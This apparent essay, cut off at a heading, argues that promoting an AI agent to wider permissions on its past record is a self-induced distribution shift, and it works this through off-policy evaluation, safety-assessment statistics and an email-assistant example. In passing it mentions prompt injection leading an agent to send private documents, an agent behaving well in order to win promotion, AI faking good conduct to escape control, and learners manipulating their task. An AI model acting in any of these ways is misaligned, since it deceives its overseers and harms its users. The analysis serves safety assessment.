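# Granting an agent more autonomy as a self-induced distribution shift

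## What is claimed when an agent is promoted on its record

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, and then carries them out through other programs. People who deploy agents usually start with narrow permissions, watch the results, and widen the permissions if the results are good. Employers treat new staff in much the same way, and the practice seems prudent.

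One objection to promoting an agent on its record is that the agent earned that record under narrow limits, and promotion removes some of them. The agent can then do things it never had the chance to do, and it will meet situations it has not met before. Its record is therefore a poorer guide to its future conduct than it seemed when the decision was made. This is a *distribution shift*, a change in which situations and actions occur, or how often, between the time someone gathers evidence and the time someone relies on it. The shift is self-induced because the agent's own good conduct brings it about.

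None of this requires the agent to change. A new model version may well behave differently, but that is a separate problem. Here we assume that the model and its instructions are the same before and after the decision, and that only its limits change.

### An assistant that handles email

An email assistant might at first draft replies, which its user reads, edits if necessary and sends. After some months of good drafts, the user lets it send replies itself. Later the user may let it archive messages, and eventually delete them. Deletion is a real concern, since an agent deleted messages from a user's inbox in 2026.

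Each of these steps is a *promotion*, a decision to give an agent wider permissions, more tools or longer unsupervised tasks because of its record. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. An agent's *action space* is the set of actions that its tools make possible and its permissions allow. *Task length* is how many steps the agent takes, or how long it works, before a person checks the result. It can grow without new tools or permissions, as when a user goes from reading every reply to checking once a week.

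An agent's power to act and its freedom from supervision can be set separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, whatever the agent's capability. It gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, which has a great deal of autonomy even though it can do almost nothing.

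Permission systems do not always separate actions that a cautious user would want separated. Gmail's permissions for connected software include one for reading mail, one for managing drafts and sending, a broader one that covers both but excludes permanent deletion, and a full one that also lets software delete messages permanently without moving them to the trash first. None allows drafting without sending, so a user who wants an assistant that only drafts has to rely on the software around the model to block sending. The first promotion may consist of changing one setting in that software.

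People seem to base what they allow an agent to do on its performance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions once an agent had made a mistake. That finding is about withholding trust after a failure, but people probably also extend trust after a run of successes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes an assistant for scientific computing, states the developers' rule as "Autonomy must follow evidence". Their agent needs approval for every workflow it submits, and they would lift that requirement for a class of actions only on evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction.

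### The argument

An agent's *record* consists of the observed outcomes of its past work and the conditions under which it did that work. The record's *support* is the set of situations and actions that had a non-zero chance of appearing in it. An angry letter from a lawyer may be in the support of the drafting assistant's record even if none arrived, because one would arrive given enough months of mail. A deletion is outside the support because it could not appear in the record however many months it covered.

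The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent produced its record under the old limits on its permissions, tools and task length.
2. Promotion changes those limits.
3. Some of the outcomes that matter after promotion depend on actions or situations that the old limits excluded or kept rare.
4. So the record is weaker evidence about the agent after promotion than it was about the agent before.

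The first two premises are true more or less by definition, so the argument depends on the third, and on how large "some" is. The conclusion is only that there is less reason to be confident that the agent will do as well with wider permissions, not that it will do worse.

A line of notation helps to separate the ways in which this can happen. Write the harm to expect from an agent as

expected harm = Σ p(s) × π(a | s) × h(s, a),

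summed over situations s and actions a. Here p(s) is how often a situation comes up, π(a | s) is how often the agent takes a given action in it, and h(s, a) is the harm that results. The record supplies direct estimates of h only for pairs of situation and action inside its support.

A new action puts weight on pairs for which there is no estimate. While the assistant only drafted, it deleted nothing, so its record contains no deletions, right or wrong. Its error rate for deletion is zero out of zero, and ten thousand more good drafts would not change that. Off-policy evaluation, the branch of statistics that uses data from one way of acting to estimate how another would have done, has to deal with this gap.

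New situations can arise even when the action is familiar. Once the assistant sends its own replies, correspondents answer text that no person has read. One of them might accept a discount that the assistant offered by mistake. Replying is a familiar action, but under the old limits the user would have removed the discount and this message would never have arrived. Longer tasks have the same effect without any new permission. If the assistant misfiles a thread on Monday and nobody checks until Friday, it works from its own mistake for most of the week.

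In the mildest version, the situations stay the same and only their frequencies change. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the record covers 900 routine messages, with errors in 1% of the replies, and 100 complaints, with errors in 10%. The overall error rate is 1.9%. After promotion, the user hands over the complaints they used to handle themselves, and complaints rise to 400 in every 1,000 messages. If the assistant handles each kind as well as before, its error rate is now 4.6%. Anyone who foresees the new mix can predict this rate by reweighting the old figures. With only five complaints in the record instead of 100, the prediction would be close to a guess.

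A promotion can bring all three at once, and the boundary between the first two is not always sharp. Stein observes that the language model underneath an agent determines its tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. If a drafting assistant follows an instruction hidden in an incoming message (a *prompt injection*), it produces a strange draft, which the user discards. With permission to send, the same assistant might email private documents to a stranger. The harm is new, but the discarded drafts would already have shown the weakness, if anyone had kept them.

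### The reviewer's share of the record

The drafting record in that example raises a further difficulty because it describes the assistant and its user together. The user's checking lowers h, and promotion removes that checking. This difficulty would remain even if the assistant received the same messages and wrote the same replies after promotion.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 drafts contain an error that matters and the user catches 55 of them. Five bad emails go out, and the record of emails sent is 99.5% good. If the assistant sent its own mail, 60 bad emails would go out, twelve times as many, even though the assistant had not changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the human who approves output before it takes effect a "reliability backstop", and credits this arrangement with the wide adoption of imperfectly reliable coding assistants.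 It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the step from drafting to sending among the changes that can make an old authorisation stale, because the next action has different consequences and may be impossible to undo. Its clearest example is a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to pushing its changes to a shared repository. The task then requires more authority, even if the model, the software around it and the list of tools are identical.

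Human review contributes more to some agents' good records than to others', and success rates do not show how much. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. The agent returned a verdict with a stated confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts went to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other of 29.6%. Someone who saw only that both met the target could not tell which relied more on clinicians.

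The obvious remedy is to log the corrections as well as the outcomes. If review is the last step, the user can work out from the 60 faulty drafts what would have happened had they been sent unreviewed. Chatrath and colleagues note that saved runs can be used to evaluate a new oversight rule only if the human's intervention does not change what happens next; otherwise, someone has to run or simulate the new arrangement. Email falls between these cases, because a log of edits gives a fair estimate of the first unreviewed message in a thread but a worse one of the fifth, as the correspondent's earlier replies were all to corrected drafts.

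### Auto-induced distributional shift

The nearest established idea in machine learning is auto-induced distributional shift, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines as a shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. The paper's main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The paper contrasts this with a crash-prediction system trained on summer data that then encounters snowy roads, a shift the system did not cause.

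"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" does not treat self-induced shifts as bad in themselves. A working collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts, which is a good outcome. The paper's concern is that a learner might come to exploit the shift without anyone intending it. In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next round. Under ordinary training, programs learned to guess zero. When an outer loop periodically replaced the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best, they often learned to manipulate the task, although the scoring rule was the same.

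Promotion resembles this, except that the overseer makes the shift in response to the agent's behaviour. The recommender changes its own inputs directly, whereas the email assistant cannot give itself permission to send. It produces good drafts, and the user judges them and changes the limits. This is mostly good news, because a promotion has a date and a list of new permissions, and the overseer can postpone or reverse it, while a recommender's audience may drift for a long time before anyone notices. Once the assistant is sending mail, though, its messages shape the replies it gets, and from then on the shift is auto-induced in the strict sense of Krueger and colleagues. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave its name to a related literature on predictions that alter what they predict, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges more interest and so makes default more likely.

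### The case for extrapolating anyway

An employee who has been careful with drafts for a year is probably careful in general, and few employers would want a separate trial before letting that person archive something. If agents also have general dispositions, such as care or a habit of following rules, then an agent's record is evidence of those dispositions, and the agent keeps them in its new role.

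In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith considers an advanced AI that must turn down chances to escape human control. Nobody can test it on a real chance without running the real risk, and a failure might leave no second try. Still, he does not think that the leap from safe tests to dangerous options makes the problem hopeless by itself. He is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance, and he adds that researchers can test an AI on a far greater range of situations than they could ever test Bob. He thinks the AI case is harder because of further problems, including that the system may be faking good behaviour and that its inner workings are opaque.

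There is some evidence that agents have stable dispositions of a limited kind. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 logs of agents at work, spanning 80 models and 12 kinds of task, and looked for features of behaviour that were stable within a task, carried over between tasks and distinguished one model from another. Only 79 of 318 candidate features passed, and these reduce to six traits, such as how much an agent plans and how talkative it is. This shows that something about a model persists when the task changes. But these are mostly traits of working style and language, and the threshold for carrying over between tasks was a correlation of only 0.3. The study also did not compare the same agent before and after somebody widened its permissions. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) cites earlier findings that models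 given a personality express it more consistently in structured settings than in open-ended conversation. This is discouraging because promotion usually moves an agent from structured settings to open-ended ones.

A better reply is that the objection may rule out too much. If only evidence from inside the new limits counts, no agent can ever earn a promotion, because it can only get a record of sending by sending. Donal Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes the same problem in economics, where researchers test a policy in one population and want to predict its effect in another. Assuming that the two populations are alike is, in a phrase he adopts, "extrapolation based on hope". But checking every way they might differ may require knowing so much about the second population that the trial in the first becomes redundant. Philosophers of science call this the extrapolator's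 circle. Escaping it, where that is possible, takes enough knowledge of the new setting to justify the comparison, but less than would settle the question by itself.

For the email assistant, partial knowledge of that kind is easy to get about sending replies but scarce about permanently deleting messages. A draft that the user approved unchanged is very nearly a sent email, so a few hundred of them are decent grounds for letting the assistant send similar replies. Nothing it did while drafting is much like choosing which messages to delete.

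## Statistical theory: what a record says about actions it does not contain

An online shop that plans to change which products it recommends wants to know how the new rule will perform before customers see it. The shop has plenty of logs, but the old rule generated them. Off-policy evaluation deals with this problem. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A promoted agent's policy is the model together with its limits, so the policy changes when the limits change, even if the model stays the same.

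### Reweighting the record

The standard method is inverse propensity scoring, which Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, describe for rewards. It works in the same way for harms. Suppose that the record has n entries, and that in entry i the agent met situation sᵢ, took action aᵢ and caused harm hᵢ. Then

estimated harm = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × hᵢ.

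Each entry counts for more if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did. Suppose the assistant answered a random 100 of 1,000 meeting requests itself and passed the other 900 to its user, and four of its answers caused a double booking. (The email numbers in this section are invented.) Under the new limits it would answer half of all requests, so each of its answers gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the estimated double-booking rate across all requests is 4 × 5/1,000, or 2%. A direct calculation gives the same result, since 4% of its answers caused a double booking and it would now answer half the requests.

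The estimate is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Formally, π_old(a | s) must be above zero wherever π_new(a | s) is. Statisticians call this condition *full support*.

It is easy to see what goes wrong without it. An action that the old policy took with probability π_old contributes, on average, π_old × (π_new/π_old) × h. The two π_old terms cancel and leave π_new × h, which is the correct amount. An action with π_old = 0 never enters the record, so it contributes nothing, whatever harm it would do. The estimate is therefore too low, on average, by

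Σ p(s) × π_new(a | s) × h(s, a), summed over the unsupported actions only.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove this result for rewards. The estimator's bias equals the negative of the expected reward on the unsupported actions, so it does not depend on n, the length of the record.

In effect, the method scores every unsupported action as zero, which is cautious only if zero is a bad score. A missing action counts as a complete failure if people score an agent's successes from 0 to 1, but as harmless if they count harms. When Sachdeva and colleagues moved the rewards in one of their experiments from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, the plain method did much worse, even though the change makes no substantive difference. People who decide on promotions mostly look for mistakes, so they risk treating missing actions as harmless.

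More data may not prevent a bad choice either. In an example from the same paper, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1, and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward may choose the bad one even with an infinite log.

### Rare actions and impossible ones

If the old limits allowed an action but the agent seldom took it, the estimate will be right on average but very noisy. Had the assistant answered only 10 of the 1,000 meeting requests, each answer would carry a weight of 50, and a single double booking would raise the estimate by five percentage points. A longer record would reduce this noise.

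*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for how much longer to test. It tracks the *missing mass*, the probability that the next run will produce a kind of failure that no earlier run produced. Testers stop once an upper bound on this probability falls below a threshold they chose beforehand. The method also allows for tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in deployment, if the difference is known. It can therefore account for the shift towards complaints in the earlier example, but not for deletions that the software blocked, because they have no old frequency to adjust.

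Longer tasks make even rare actions hard to handle, because the weights for the steps multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 successive actions, the run's weight exceeds 3,000, and one such run can outweigh the rest of the record. Sachdeva and colleagues give this exponential growth as a reason to study single decisions first.

Permissions usually make actions impossible rather than rare. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, notes that failures of support are common because real systems contain hard eligibility rules and safety constraints, such as a clinical guideline that rules out a treatment for certain patients. An email assistant without permission to delete is subject to the same kind of rule.

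Statisticians have found ways around some of these rules. Tamano's method uses earlier situations in place of current ones. A patient whom the guideline excludes today may have looked, a month ago, much like patients who later received the treatment. The method requires that the treatment had some chance of following from the earlier situation, and that the outcome model's errors do not depend on the current situation once the earlier situation and the action are fixed. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses cases close to a rule's boundary. If an assistant may approve refunds up to $50, customers who asked for $49 and $51 are nearly alike, and comparing them shows what a refund does near the limit. Narita and colleagues applied their method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that offering coupons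 to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

Both methods help when a promotion moves an existing limit, such as raising the refund ceiling from $50 to $60, but they do little when it introduces a new kind of action. The assistant was never allowed to delete anything, so the chance of a deletion was zero in every earlier and current situation, and no boundary has deletions on one side. To draw conclusions away from the boundary, Narita and colleagues also have to assume that the difference in average results between any two actions is the same in every situation, which is doubtful for deleting and archiving.

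*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator of the environment on logged runs, then estimates how well a different language model would do by letting it act in the simulator. This avoids the weights, but a simulator trained on logs without deletions has no data on what follows a deletion, so it can only extrapolate, however realistic its output looks.

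In general, the missing information has to come from trying the new actions. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that old data alone cannot remove the bias when many actions lack support, unless one can learn how every action's reward depends on the situation. They propose using the log for familiar actions and new trials only for unfamiliar ones. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents from their logs, includes a proof that some fresh runs are necessary. The proof is based on how many runs it takes to distinguish possible worlds in which the changed agent is more or less likely to do harm.

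### An example with 600 clean tasks

Suppose the assistant has completed 600 tasks without a failure. If each task fails independently with the same probability ε, the chance of 600 clean tasks is (1 − ε)^600. This chance is 5% when ε is about 0.5%, and smaller when ε is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same formula to rules for promoting AI agents. It finds that a threshold of ten clean approvals is compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent working unattended would have five expected failures over 1,000 actions and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

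Now the user promotes the assistant, and 10% of its tasks come to involve new actions. The record puts no limit on how often those tasks fail, so the only safe bound for them is 100%. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.45%,

or about 10.5%, some 21 times the old figure. The true rate may be far lower, and it could even be zero. The calculation only shows how much the record rules out.

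Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a new policy in this way, into a part that the old data can estimate and a part that they cannot. Filling in the best and worst possible outcomes for the second part gives limits on the policy's value, known as Manski bounds. Narrowing these bounds requires an assumption about the new actions. Khan and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that risk changes by no more than a known amount between similar situations. The table applies a crude version of this idea to the assistant by assuming a limit on how much worse the tasks with new actions can be.

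| Assumption about tasks with new actions | Bound after 600 clean tasks | Bound after 6,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.45% | 10.045% |
| Failure rate at most 20 percentage points above the old one | 2.5% | 2.05% |
| Failure rate at most 2 percentage points above the old one | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| Same failure rate as before | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Ten times as much experience with the old tasks barely changes the bound in the first row but cuts it to a tenth in the last. A long record is therefore of little use unless one already has good reason to think the new actions resemble the old ones.

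Khan and colleagues stress that the similarity has to come from knowledge of the domain, because it cannot be checked against the log. They suggest trying several values for the permitted change in risk to see how the conclusion changes, as the table does. On two partly synthetic data sets, their bounds were valid and narrower than bounds that did not assume smoothness. However, their assumption compares situations for a single action that occurred in at least some of them. For deletion, the user would have to compare one action with another, which is a stronger assumption. The comparison may also rest on little data. If archiving is the action most similar to deleting and only 30 of the 600 tasks involved it, the 95% bound on the risk for archiving alone is about 9.5%.

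The calculation has other assumptions too, and most of them are generous to the assistant:

- The 600 tasks were independent. If the assistant handled one long thread 200 times, those tasks say less than 200 separate ones would. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore treats the number from the formula as a minimum.
- The failure rate in the record is the assistant's own, with no user correcting its drafts.
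- Familiar tasks go on failing at the old rate. This would be false for an agent that behaved well in order to be promoted.
- The user knows that new actions will occur in 10% of tasks. One way to estimate this share is to give the model its logged situations again with the new tools listed, and count how often it selects one, without carrying anything out.
- All failures count the same, so a misspelt name is as bad as a lost contract.

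The bound is almost the same whether the new actions arrive with new tasks or replace old ways of doing existing ones. In the second case, all the old risk might have been in the 90% of tasks that stay the same, so the bound is 0.5% + 10%, or 10.5%.

People easily forget assumptions like these once they have a number to quote. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates that put an upper bound on the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that the certificates hold only under assumptions that an audit does not test, including assumptions about carrying results from one setting to another.

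Sachdeva and colleagues describe three broad ways to deal with the gap. The first is to forbid every action without support, which for an agent means no promotion. The second is to fill in the missing outcomes, either with the worst possible value or with a statistical model's predictions. The third is to cap the share of decisions that may use unsupported actions. They tested all three on a set of labelled images and on credit card data. Forbidding unsupported actions performed poorly, probably because the best action was often among them. Using predictions worked well when the model was good, but results deteriorated as the researchers made the model worse. The cap did well on both data sets without needing such a model, and they recommend it.

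For the assistant, a cap would mean allowing new actions in 1% of tasks instead of 10%. Without further assumptions, the bound would then be about 1.5%. But Sachdeva and colleagues measured average performance, and a cap on how often an agent deletes things does not limit how much it deletes at once.

Fresh trials are the other way to lower the bound. Suppose the user tests the new actions under conditions similar to their later use, and 53 trials in a row are clean. The bound for tasks with new actions then falls to about 5.5%, and the overall bound to about 1%. (Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the overall bound is at least 90%, not 95%.) Additional old tasks could not achieve this, however many there were, because the overall bound would stay above 10%.

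### How much of the old record carries over

In the example, old evidence counts fully for familiar tasks and not at all for new ones. Engineers who assess safety-critical systems often want to give old evidence partial weight, because a changed setting may be largely like the old one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for such cases.

Bayesian statistics starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing someone's beliefs about an unknown quantity before they see the evidence, and then updates it with that evidence. For a failure rate, a complete prior must specify how likely every possible rate is. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail, and it has a large effect on the answer when the evidence contains few failures or none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a few statements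 they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with such statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the evidence, and reports that level of confidence.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use the method to carry evidence from one setting to another. Their example is a self-driving vehicle that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The vehicle itself does not change. They divide its driving into scenarios, and the unknowns are the probabilities of failure per scenario in winter and in summer. The assessor's beliefs have to satisfy three constraints:

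1. With confidence θ, the winter failure probability is at most ε.
2. With the same confidence θ, the summer failure probability is at most ε.
3. With confidence φ, the summer failure probability is no higher than the winter one.

In their example θ is 80%, ε is 1 in 10,000 and φ is 90%. They want to support the claim that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, which is a weaker bound than ε. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios support this claim as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The benefit of the old record levels off as it grows.

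The ceiling is easier to understand with a particular set of beliefs that satisfies all three constraints. Call a season "safe" if its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and "unsafe" if it is slightly above 1 in 1,000. The assessor might hold that:

- both seasons are safe (70%);
- winter is unsafe and summer is safe (10%);
- both are unsafe, and equally so (10%);
- winter is safe and summer is unsafe (10%).

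A long enough run of clean winter scenarios makes an unsafe winter very unlikely, which nearly rules out two of these possibilities. It doesn't count against the possibility that only winter is safe, because the assessor would expect a clean winter in that case too. The remaining possibilities are that both seasons are safe, which started at 70%, and that only winter is, which started at 10%. Confidence in summer safety therefore cannot rise above 70/80, or 87.5%, until the vehicle has driven in summer, however long the winter record is.

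### Could a promotion meet the "no worse" condition?

The third constraint connects the two seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify its 90% figure on the grounds that conditions are milder in summer. The vehicle does the same job in both seasons, but in their example adverse scenarios, such as driving in rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

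Promotion seldom meets this condition. Moving from drafting to sending fails it outright, because it removes the user's corrections. Permission to delete is a less extreme case. The assistant can still make all its old mistakes and can now make new ones, so its failure rate will fall only if deletion replaces actions that failed more often.

Some promotions do pass. Suppose the assistant used to guess from old emails when its user was free, and the user now lets it read the calendar. The assistant can look up what it used to guess, its access is read-only, and the user still reviews its drafts. There is a good argument that failures will become rarer, and an assessor could reasonably put φ at 90% or more. A promotion could also come with easier work, as when the user lets the assistant send meeting confirmations but keeps the difficult letters. However, the confirmations would then go out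 unreviewed, which counts against the benefit of easier work, and the user would need figures for both effects.

In the earlier version by Zhao and colleagues, the new setting gets no separate prior confidence, so any confidence in it depends on the claim that it is no worse than the old one. If φ, the assessor's confidence in that claim, is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence in the new setting is zero, whatever the record shows. With θ at 90%, an assessor who gives the claim a 10% chance or less therefore gets nothing from the old evidence. The whole record carries over if the assessor is certain of the claim, but even a small doubt matters. In one of their examples, the record was just long enough to establish the required safety in the old setting. An assessor with 99% confidence in the "no worse" claim still needed new evidence equal to more than a quarter of the old record,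 and one with 80% confidence needed about two and a half times the old record.

They also found that an extremely long clean record can increase the amount of new testing required, because it may be a sign that the old setting was exceptionally easy. An agent that has made no mistakes in 50,000 tasks may be very reliable, or its permissions may have been so narrow that it could hardly have made one.

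A failure rate also lumps different failures together. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. It shows that such logs can lead to over-optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log of which drafts the user edited has the same defect if it does not separate clumsy wording from a wrong recipient. While the user reads every draft, either mistake takes a few seconds to fix. Once the assistant sends its own mail, a wrong recipient is much worse than clumsy wording, so a promotion that leaves the total number of failures unchanged could still make things worse.

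The method is probably most defensible when applied to part of a promotion. If the review stays in place, a user could argue that the 90% of tasks that are familiar are no riskier than before, and carry over the record for those. The other 10% would need separate evidence.

### Earning confidence one period at a time

A natural way to gather that evidence is to allow a little operation, then allow more if it goes well. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) used this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably approve new aircraft software. The requirement is that no catastrophic failure should occur in the entire life of an aircraft type, which may mean hundreds of millions of flights, but there might be about 1,000 test flights before approval.

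Their argument begins with the possibility that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If the probability of this is P, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability f, then

probability of n flights without failure = P + (1 − P) × (1 − f)^n.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. Careful development and checking can make P high, and failure-free flights give some assurance about the second term. A thousand test flights are too few to support a claim about an aircraft type's whole service life, but they may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without failure, the larger record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

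Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how quickly such a programme can expand. They call the process *confidence bootstrapping*, and the amount of future operation that the evidence supports at a chosen level of confidence the *confidence horizon*. Again they use the least favourable prior. The horizon turns out to be a multiple k of the failure-free operation so far, and k depends on how confident the assessor was at the start that the system has no dangerous faults. For 95% confidence that nothing will go wrong, the figures are:

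| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | Initial confidence needed that the system is fault-free |
|---|---|
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

With 600 clean tasks and 82% initial confidence, a user could be 95% confident that the next 600 would also be clean. If they were, the horizon would grow to 1,200 tasks, and if those were clean too, to 2,400. With 50% initial confidence, the first horizon is only 120 tasks. In the least favourable case behind the second row, the fault had roughly an even chance of staying hidden so far. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would probably not appear in the next period either.

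Confidence in predictions far beyond past experience has to come mostly from an initial belief that the system has no dangerous faults. To be 95% confident that a system will run without failure for 100 times as much operation as has been observed, an assessor must start out about 95% confident that it has no such faults. This is a serious obstacle for agents built on language models, since few people would give even 50% odds that such an agent has none. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of perfection is plausible for very simple systems, but not in general for vehicle software that depends on machine learning. They allow the assessor to assume instead that the failure rate is below some very small number, which gives nearly the same results over short periods but stops working over long ones.

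A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than one of constant size, though continued clean operation keeps extending the horizon. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the total amount of operation after time t is proportional to t². The extra time the fleet can run before it reaches its horizon then satisfies (t + extra)² = (k + 1) × t², which gives extra = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size can run five more years for each year of clean operation, and a steadily growing one can run about a year and a half.

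Throughout these calculations, the fleet grows by adding vehicles that do the same thing. Bishop and colleagues state that the calculation holds with certainty only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Past and future operation must also involve the same mix of conditions, so summer driving does not count as evidence for winter driving. They suggest that evidence could still apply after a change that demonstrably makes things no worse, which is again the condition that most promotions fail.

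Bootstrapping therefore suits a user who wants to let the assistant send 50 routine replies a day instead of 10, as long as nobody reviewed the replies in the record and the new ones are of the same kind. It doesn't work for the first deletions, because it extends past operation by a multiple and the record contains no deletions to multiply. Confidence in those has to come entirely from other sources, such as tests on a copy of the mailbox or a backup that makes mistakes reversible. The user can apply bootstrapping to deletion only after some deletions have gone well.

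## Mathematical theory: widening the permitted actions in small steps

If a large promotion goes too far beyond the agent's record, the user could promote the agent in small steps and gather evidence at each one, much as doctors raise the dose of a new drug. This *staged widening* seems to keep every step close to what the user has already seen, but some steps may still fall outside it.

The record contains no instance of a newly permitted action, so full support fails for a small step that adds one just as it does for a large step. Two assistants could behave identically in everything their users have allowed so far and differ only in how they would carry out the next action they are allowed, one carefully and the other recklessly. Their records would be the same, so no analysis of the records could tell them apart.

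A small step makes the new action more like the old ones. Spending $101 resembles spending $100 more than spending $5,000 does. To turn this resemblance into a guarantee, the user needs a measure of distance between actions and an assumption about how much risk can change over a given distance. As with deletion in the previous section, risk has to vary smoothly between actions, not only between situations.

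### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting on a list without ever trying one whose value falls below a safety threshold h. One of their applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could hurt the patient. Without any assumptions they call the task "hopeless", since one would not even know where to start. SafeOpt therefore needs four things:

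1. **A safe starting set.** Someone must already know at least one setting that is safe.
2. **Confidence bounds.** A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the safety of each setting from noisy measurements and puts a range around the prediction. The range is narrow near settings that the algorithm has tried and wide far from them. Write ℓ(x) for the lower end of the range at setting x.
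3. **A Lipschitz constant L.** This is a limit on how fast safety can change. Between two settings a distance d apart, safety differs by at most L × d.
4. **A rule for admitting new settings.** A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The rule takes a pessimistic estimate of safety at a familiar setting and subtracts the most that safety could fall between that setting and the new one. If the result still meets the threshold, the new setting is safe to try.

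At each round, SafeOpt selects the settings in the safe set that might be the best, and those near the edge that might help to admit others. Of these, it tries the one with the widest range of plausible values. The measurement narrows that range, which can raise its lower end, ℓ(x), and so admit more settings. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and that it eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach.

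*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) builds the reachable region step by step. The region starts with the known safe setting, and each step adds every setting that the assumption certifies from those already included, until nothing new qualifies. Settings outside this region stay out of reach, even if they are safe. For example, if an agent's purchases were risky between $225 and $500 but safe above $500 because the bank confirms large payments by phone, no series of small increases would get past the risky range.

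The method has worked on real hardware. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the software that controls a small drone's position. In each five-second test flight, the drone had to move one metre. The search started from a stable setting that performed poorly. The algorithm tried 30 settings, none of them unsafe, and found one that made the drone move quickly and smoothly. A standard optimiser would have begun with a setting that made the drone unstable.

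They also point out that the safety threshold cannot equal the performance of the starting setting, because the algorithm could not then certify any nearby setting as safe. Likewise, an agent that only just meets the required standard has no margin, so this method would not let its user widen the permitted actions, however long the agent's record.

### Raising a spending limit

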